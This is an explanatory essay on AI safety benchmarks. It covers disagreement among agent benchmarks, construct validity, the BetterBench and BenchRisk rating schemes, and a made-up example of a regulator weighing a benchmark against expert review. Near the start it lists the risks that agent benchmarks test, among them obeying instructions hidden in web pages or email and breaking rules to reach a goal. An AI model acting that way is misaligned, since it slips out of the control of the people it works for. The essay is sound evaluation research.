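*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 models on four agent benchmarks and found no agreement among the four rankings. Kendall's W, which measures agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.10, equivalent to an average correlation of about −0.2 between pairs of rankings. Four random rankings would average a W of 0.25. However, the benchmarks covered three different risks: carrying out harmful tasks, obeying instructions hidden in a web page or email, and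 breaking rules to reach a goal. A model that avoids one may still be prone to another. The result is therefore a reason not to rank agents by "safety" in general, but it doesn't show that any of the four benchmarks would rank models differently on new tasks of the same kind.

A ranking can also be wrong when some developers give their models more practice with the test format than others do. Experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that newer models' lead on some capability tests came from such practice. For these reasons, Koyejo treats the ImageNet result as proof that a benchmark can keep models in the same order, and says that each benchmark needs its own evidence. A developer could gather some of that evidence by writing new prompts of the same kind and checking whether earlier versions of its model still rank in the same order.

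### The broader the claim, the more evidence it needs

Comparing two versions of a model takes less evidence than claiming that the model is safe, as in Kane's chain of claims. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that the further a claim goes beyond what a test measured, the stronger the evidence has to be. Its example is GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The last column applies the same reasoning to a refusal test.

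| Claim from a GPQA score | Further evidence needed | Similar claim from a refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| The model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these three sciences | The questions cover the subjects well, and results hold on other questions | It refuses blunt requests like those in the test |
| It can answer graduate-level science questions in general | Scores predict results on other measures, such as real graduate exams | It refuses harmful requests from real users |
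| It has a general ability to reason | Scores agree with other tests of reasoning and don't merely reflect knowledge or memory | It is safe |

GPQA supports the narrowest claim fairly well because experts wrote its questions and people with expert knowledge score much higher on it than non-experts. Evidence that GPQA scores predict later performance on specialised exams would help support the second claim, but Salaudeen and colleagues found none. For the third claim, it isn't clear whether GPQA measures scientific reasoning or knowledge of particular subjects.

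Under this rule, a flawed test can also have some value. A test designed to measure reasoning may fail at that and still be a good measure of exam performance. Salaudeen and colleagues criticise the habit of calling a test useless because it doesn't measure the abstract quality in its title.

They also point out that if a score reliably predicts an observable outcome, people can use it for that prediction without agreeing on what the test measures. A refusal score that predicted confirmed frauds per million conversations would help a bank choose a chatbot, even if nobody could say whether "safety" was a single property. But hardly anyone has compared safety scores with such outcomes.

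Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a summary for policymakers, reduces the method to three questions that are easy to ask of a company's press release: what is the claim, what did the test measure, and do the two match? Salaudeen and colleagues say that how good the match has to be depends on the decision. They advise setting the maximum acceptable risk before looking at the evidence, demanding independent replication when errors could do serious harm, and recording any remaining gaps with a date for re-evaluation. The same score could then justify using a model for puzzles but not for deciding which patients to treat first.

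### Two schemes for rating benchmarks

Few buyers have time to examine a benchmark this closely, and two teams have tried to do some of the work for them. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) rates 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria drawn from published advice and interviews with more than 20 people, including policymakers and developers. The criteria cover a benchmark's design, implementation, documentation and maintenance. They include, for example, whether domain experts took part in the design, whether the code works, and whether users can report mistakes.

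A benchmark gets 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for mentioning it without meeting it, and 0 otherwise. At least two reviewers rated each benchmark and agreed on the final scores. Reuel and colleagues regard an average of 10 as reasonably good. The 24 benchmarks averaged 10.8 for design but 6.2 for implementation. For example, 17 of them had no script that made it easy to reproduce the published results. GPQA averaged 11.0 overall, and MMLU, the widely used general knowledge test, came last with 5.5.

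BetterBench weights all its criteria equally, so a developer can raise its benchmark's rating by adding comments to the code instead of checking whether the test works. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that even easy improvements make a benchmark better. A more serious limit is that BetterBench doesn't assess construct validity, which would take experts in each subject. GPQA's good rating therefore means its builders designed and documented it well, but a model's score on it still can't support a broad claim about reasoning, as the table above shows.

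#### How BenchRisk counts points

In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), McGregor, Lu and colleagues present BenchRisk, a scheme that focuses on real-world decisions. They borrowed its method from engineering and information security, where people list the ways a system could fail and what would make each failure less likely or less serious. They examined 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead its users, along with 196 remedies.

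Each possible failure has a severity from 0 to 1 and starts with a likelihood of 1. Multiplying the two gives the risk, and a benchmark earns points for reducing it. One of the failures is that developers can run the test as often as they like, which lets them keep adjusting a model until it passes. The calculation for a benchmark that restricts such runs goes as follows:

1. The severity is 0.8, so the initial risk is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.
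2. Restricting runs cuts the likelihood by 0.7, from 1 to 0.3.
3. The remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.
4. The benchmark earns the difference, 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56, or about 0.6 points.

AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark that grades chatbots from Poor to Excellent, gets these points because it restricts runs, while WinoGrande, a public test of common sense, gets none. Another remedy that halved the remaining likelihood would reduce the risk to 0.12 and earn another 0.12 points. BenchRisk adds up the points in each of five dimensions and converts the totals to a scale from 0 (no known risk reduced) to 100 (all known risk removed).

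| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 |
| MLCommons version 0.5 | 21 | 34 | 48 | 36 | 66 |
| BBQ | 0 | 66 | 51 | 81 | 47 |
| TruthfulQA | 0 | 42 | 31 | 79 | 37 |
| AIR-Bench | 4 | 33 | 43 | 43 | 45 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 0 | 12 | 59 | 20 | 35 |

Longevity is how well a benchmark is protected against losing its value over time, and intelligibility is how easily users can understand its results. AILuminate has the highest average of the 26 benchmarks, at 74. Its weakest dimension is comprehensiveness, a common problem because no set of prompts can cover everything people might ask a general chatbot. Most of the other benchmarks score badly on longevity, mainly because academics publish their test questions so that other researchers can check the results. McGregor and colleagues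 agree that publishing the questions is good for science, and don't think every benchmark should be secret.

#### Can anyone trust the ratings?

The points in BenchRisk are based on expert judgement. For example, experts estimated that restricting runs makes the failure 70% less likely, but no experiment showed this. If they had chosen 40%, AILuminate would have earned 0.32 points for restricting runs instead of 0.56. BenchRisk invites outsiders to propose changes to these values, which may improve them without testing them by experiment.

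Raters also disagree about which remedies a benchmark uses. Five of McGregor's co-authors separately assessed BBQ, the test of social bias, against the list of 196. All five agreed on 117 remedies, one dissented on 33, and they split three to two on 46. On average, two raters agreed on about 79% of the remedies. Corrected for chance, the Fleiss' kappa was 0.53, which McGregor and colleagues describe as moderate agreement. Some disagreements were mistakes and others were differences of opinion. For the published scores, two reviewers discussed each benchmark until they agreed, which probably removed many mistakes, but a different pair might have settled on different answers.

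AILuminate's high score needs particularly careful interpretation because some of the same people built both the benchmark and BenchRisk, the scheme used to rate it. BenchRisk began as a list of problems that MLCommons found in version 0.5 of its safety test, and the team then worked to fix them in AILuminate. A benchmark can be expected to score well on faults that its own builders set out to correct. McGregor and colleagues say their method probably favours the benchmarks they examined early, though they also describe a bias in the other direction. This doesn't show that AILuminate's score is wrong, and its improvement on version 0.5 may well be real, but the comparison with other teams' benchmarks is less certain.

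The two schemes also rate the same tests differently. BetterBench rates GPQA twice as highly as MMLU, while BenchRisk gives them nearly equal averages of 43 and 40. McGregor and colleagues found no significant relationship between the two sets of ratings. They explain that the schemes measure different things, which is plausible because BetterBench rewards public test data, while BenchRisk often rewards secrecy. If so, neither rating can be treated as a measure of a benchmark's overall quality.

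Neither paper reports the test needed to validate its scheme, which is whether highly rated benchmarks lead to better decisions, or at least whether their rankings hold up better on fresh prompts. Reuel and colleagues checked BetterBench against its own criteria and asked prospective users for comments, which is evidence that the criteria look sensible. McGregor's team compared longevity ratings with how quickly models improved on seven benchmarks. ARC-AGI, a private set of abstract puzzles, had the best longevity rating of the seven and lasted longest, but the team considered the sample far too small for a conclusion.

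Both lists are still useful to someone building a benchmark, who can use them to find faults and fix the ones that matter without needing a precise total. The evidence behind the schemes doesn't justify a buyer picking the benchmark with the highest rating. BenchRisk's maintainers also plan to accept benchmark authors' statements about their own practices without requiring proof, so authors could easily inflate a rating if it became commercially valuable.

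### An invented decision

How much a benchmark's faults matter depends on what its users would do without it. The figures in the following example are made up and don't come from real models.

A regulator considers 1,000 candidate models, 100 of which are unsafe. A benchmark catches 70% of the unsafe models and wrongly flags 20% of the safe ones. The regulator could also have experts review each model, which would catch 50% of the unsafe models and wrongly hold back 10% of the safe ones. After a year, developers have learned to train for the benchmark, and it catches only 40% of the unsafe models. For simplicity, we assume it still flags 20% of the safe ones.

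| Procedure | Unsafe models released | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 | 0 |
| New benchmark alone | 30 | 180 |
| Expert review alone | 50 | 90 |
| Weakened benchmark alone | 60 | 180 |
| Expert review and weakened benchmark | 30 | 252 |

If the regulator had no check before, the new benchmark cuts unsafe releases from 10% of candidates to 3%. Even after developers have spent a year training models for the test, it still stops more unsafe models than having no check.

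If the regulator previously used expert review, replacing it with the benchmark looks sensible at first, because unsafe releases fall from 5% to 3%. But a year later the rate is 6%, worse than before the switch, and the experts may have found other jobs.

The last row assumes that the regulator holds back any model that fails either check, and that the two checks' errors are independent. The benchmark misses 60% of the 100 unsafe models and the experts miss half of those, so 30 unsafe models are released. That is 3% of all candidates, even though each check is poor by itself.

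How much a benchmark helps depends on whether it catches unsafe models that the experts miss. Unsafe releases would stay at 5% if the experts caught every unsafe model that the benchmark caught, and would fall to 1% if the two never caught the same model. A benchmark therefore adds more to a review that works differently, such as long conversations with the model, than to a second set of short prompts.

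### What to settle before using the score

The example shows why a benchmark's users need to name the decision it will support. The weakened benchmark is a bad replacement for the experts but can be a good addition to them. It can also help them choose which models to review. It flags 220 models, 40 of them unsafe. If the experts have time to review only 220 models, they will find about 20 of the 40 unsafe ones by reviewing those flagged, compared with about 11 unsafe models in a random selection. Describing the benchmark as "for assessing safety" is too vague to help users judge whether it suits any of these three uses.

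The evidence has to fit that decision too. For the regulator, the most important fact is that the new benchmark catches 70% of unsafe models, which somebody has to establish by testing. Suppose its builders try it on 20 models already known to be unsafe and it catches 14, or 70%. The true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, so the benchmark might be no better than the experts. The 20 models also need to resemble the ones the regulator will see. Models with their refusal training deliberately removed are convenient for such a trial, but they are probably easier to catch than a model with one subtle fault.

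A test that makes many errors can still be useful if its users know which kind of error it makes. A flag is good grounds for refusing a release if the test never flags safe models, even if it misses most unsafe ones. Likewise, a pass is good grounds for approval if the test never misses an unsafe model, even if it raises many false alarms. The regulator's benchmark makes both kinds of error. When it is new, only 28% of the models it flags are unsafe, so a flag is a reason to investigate. A pass reduces the chance that a model is unsafe from 10% to 4%, or to about 8% once the benchmark has weakened, so a pass is not proof of safety.

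#### Putting a price on both errors

The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how much damage each kind of error does. Compared with no check, the new benchmark stops 70 unsafe models and holds back 180 safe ones. It is worth using if releasing an unsafe model does more than about 2.6 times as much damage as holding back a safe one, since 180/70 ≈ 2.6. For the weakened benchmark, the threshold is 4.5 times.

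Adding the weakened benchmark to the expert review stops another 20 unsafe models but holds back another 162 safe ones, so it is worthwhile only if releasing an unsafe model is at least 8.1 times as bad as holding back a safe one. That is easy to believe for a model that might help someone make a weapon, but less obvious for a homework helper that might at worst make an occasional rude joke. Replacing the expert review with the weakened benchmark is a mistake at any ratio, because it releases more unsafe models and holds back more safe ones.

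These calculations leave out the cost of the checks. An expert review of 1,000 models might cost a hundred times as much as a benchmark, and a regulator with a small budget may not be able to afford it. The regulator then has to compare the benchmark with the review it can afford, which might cover only 50 models.

#### Gaming, displacement and retirement

In the example, training for the test does more damage than any original fault in the benchmark. The regulator can't assume that the 70% detection rate will last, and should ask how far it could fall before the benchmark stopped being worth using. If only unsafe releases matter, the benchmark beats the experts as long as it catches more than half of the unsafe models. Hidden prompts, limits on repeated attempts and changes of format may slow the decline. Unless it pays staff for higher scores, a developer that uses the benchmark privately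 faces less of this risk, because it gains nothing by fooling its own test.

The regulator should also find out which other checks people will drop once they have a benchmark score. This is easy to overlook because it isn't a property of the benchmark. A test that catches 40% of unsafe models helps if nobody was checking before, but does harm if it replaces a better review. The risk is greatest when the score is cheap and the better evidence is expensive, as with the long trials and internal testing that many practitioners prefer to public benchmarks. One protection is a written rule that the review must go ahead even if a model passes the benchmark. Another is to check a year later whether the review still has its staff and budget.

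Finally, a benchmark needs a date or a trigger for retirement. Akhtar and colleagues advise builders to set the rules for revising or retiring a benchmark during its design, before anyone has a stake in keeping it. BetterBench doesn't rate benchmarks on retirement because, as Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024) explains, nobody can assess the retirement of a benchmark that is still in use. Reviewers could still check whether the builders have published a retirement rule.

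When to drop the benchmark depends on how it is used. Suppose releasing an unsafe model is ten times as bad as holding back a safe one. If the benchmark replaces the experts, it should be dropped once it catches fewer than about 59% of unsafe models. This limit is higher than the 50% above because the benchmark also causes more false alarms than the experts. If the benchmark is added to their review, it is worth keeping until it catches fewer than about 32%. A regulator could test it every six months on a new set of models known to be unsafe and apply the limit that matches its use.

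That plan fails if nobody runs the six-monthly tests. An expiry date, like the sunset clauses that Gasser and colleagues propose, covers this case because the benchmark lapses by default. A benchmark retired from one use can still have others, since a developer can use even a saturated benchmark to detect a sudden drop in scores.

### The case for using no number

Some critics would leave the benchmark out even when it passes these checks on paper. Their best argument is that a score changes how people behave, which the table of unsafe releases doesn't account for. Experts who know that a model has passed may look less carefully. Developers may spend time on the test that they would have spent on safety. Buyers may drop their own precautions because the product has an official grade. Without a score, all of them would at least know that they had to check for themselves. Reuel and colleagues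 cite an environmental scientist who similarly thinks that pollution benchmarks should never be the basis of a final decision, and that a misleading one is the worst outcome.

The example shows how large these effects would have to be for the regulator to do better with the experts alone. The weakened benchmark lets 60 unsafe models through to the experts, who normally catch half of them. If a pass makes the experts so complacent that they catch fewer than one in six, more than 50 unsafe models will be released, and the regulator would have done better without the benchmark. The same is true if developers neglect safety in favour of the test until 17% of candidates are unsafe instead of 10%. Smaller effects of both kinds could together have the same result. If the experts' detection rate fell to 35% and the share of unsafe candidates rose to 13%, about 51 unsafe models would be released.

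Nobody has measured these effects for AI safety benchmarks, so the critics may be right in some cases. But their argument assumes that people will misuse benchmark scores and that experts will judge well. Experts also miss things, can be lobbied, and may apply different standards to different companies. In the example, they miss half of the unsafe models, and the regulator knows this only because somebody counted the misses. If there is no expert review, not using the benchmark means releasing all 100 unsafe models.

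To keep much of the information while reducing the temptation to misuse it, the experts could write down their own verdict before they see the score. The regulator could also publish the kinds of request a model failed on and leave out the total. Koyejo mentions that regulators who lack good evidence in advance could instead keep a product's release controlled and reversible. A company might start with a few thousand users and expand only if monitoring finds no serious problems. This requires little trust in any benchmark, but it wouldn't prevent harm that a single user could do on the first day.

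The case for going without a benchmark score is strongest when a good review already exists, developers have much to gain from passing the benchmark, and the review's funders would treat a pass as a reason to cut the review. A regulator in that position should leave the benchmark to developers, who can use it to find faults before the review begins.
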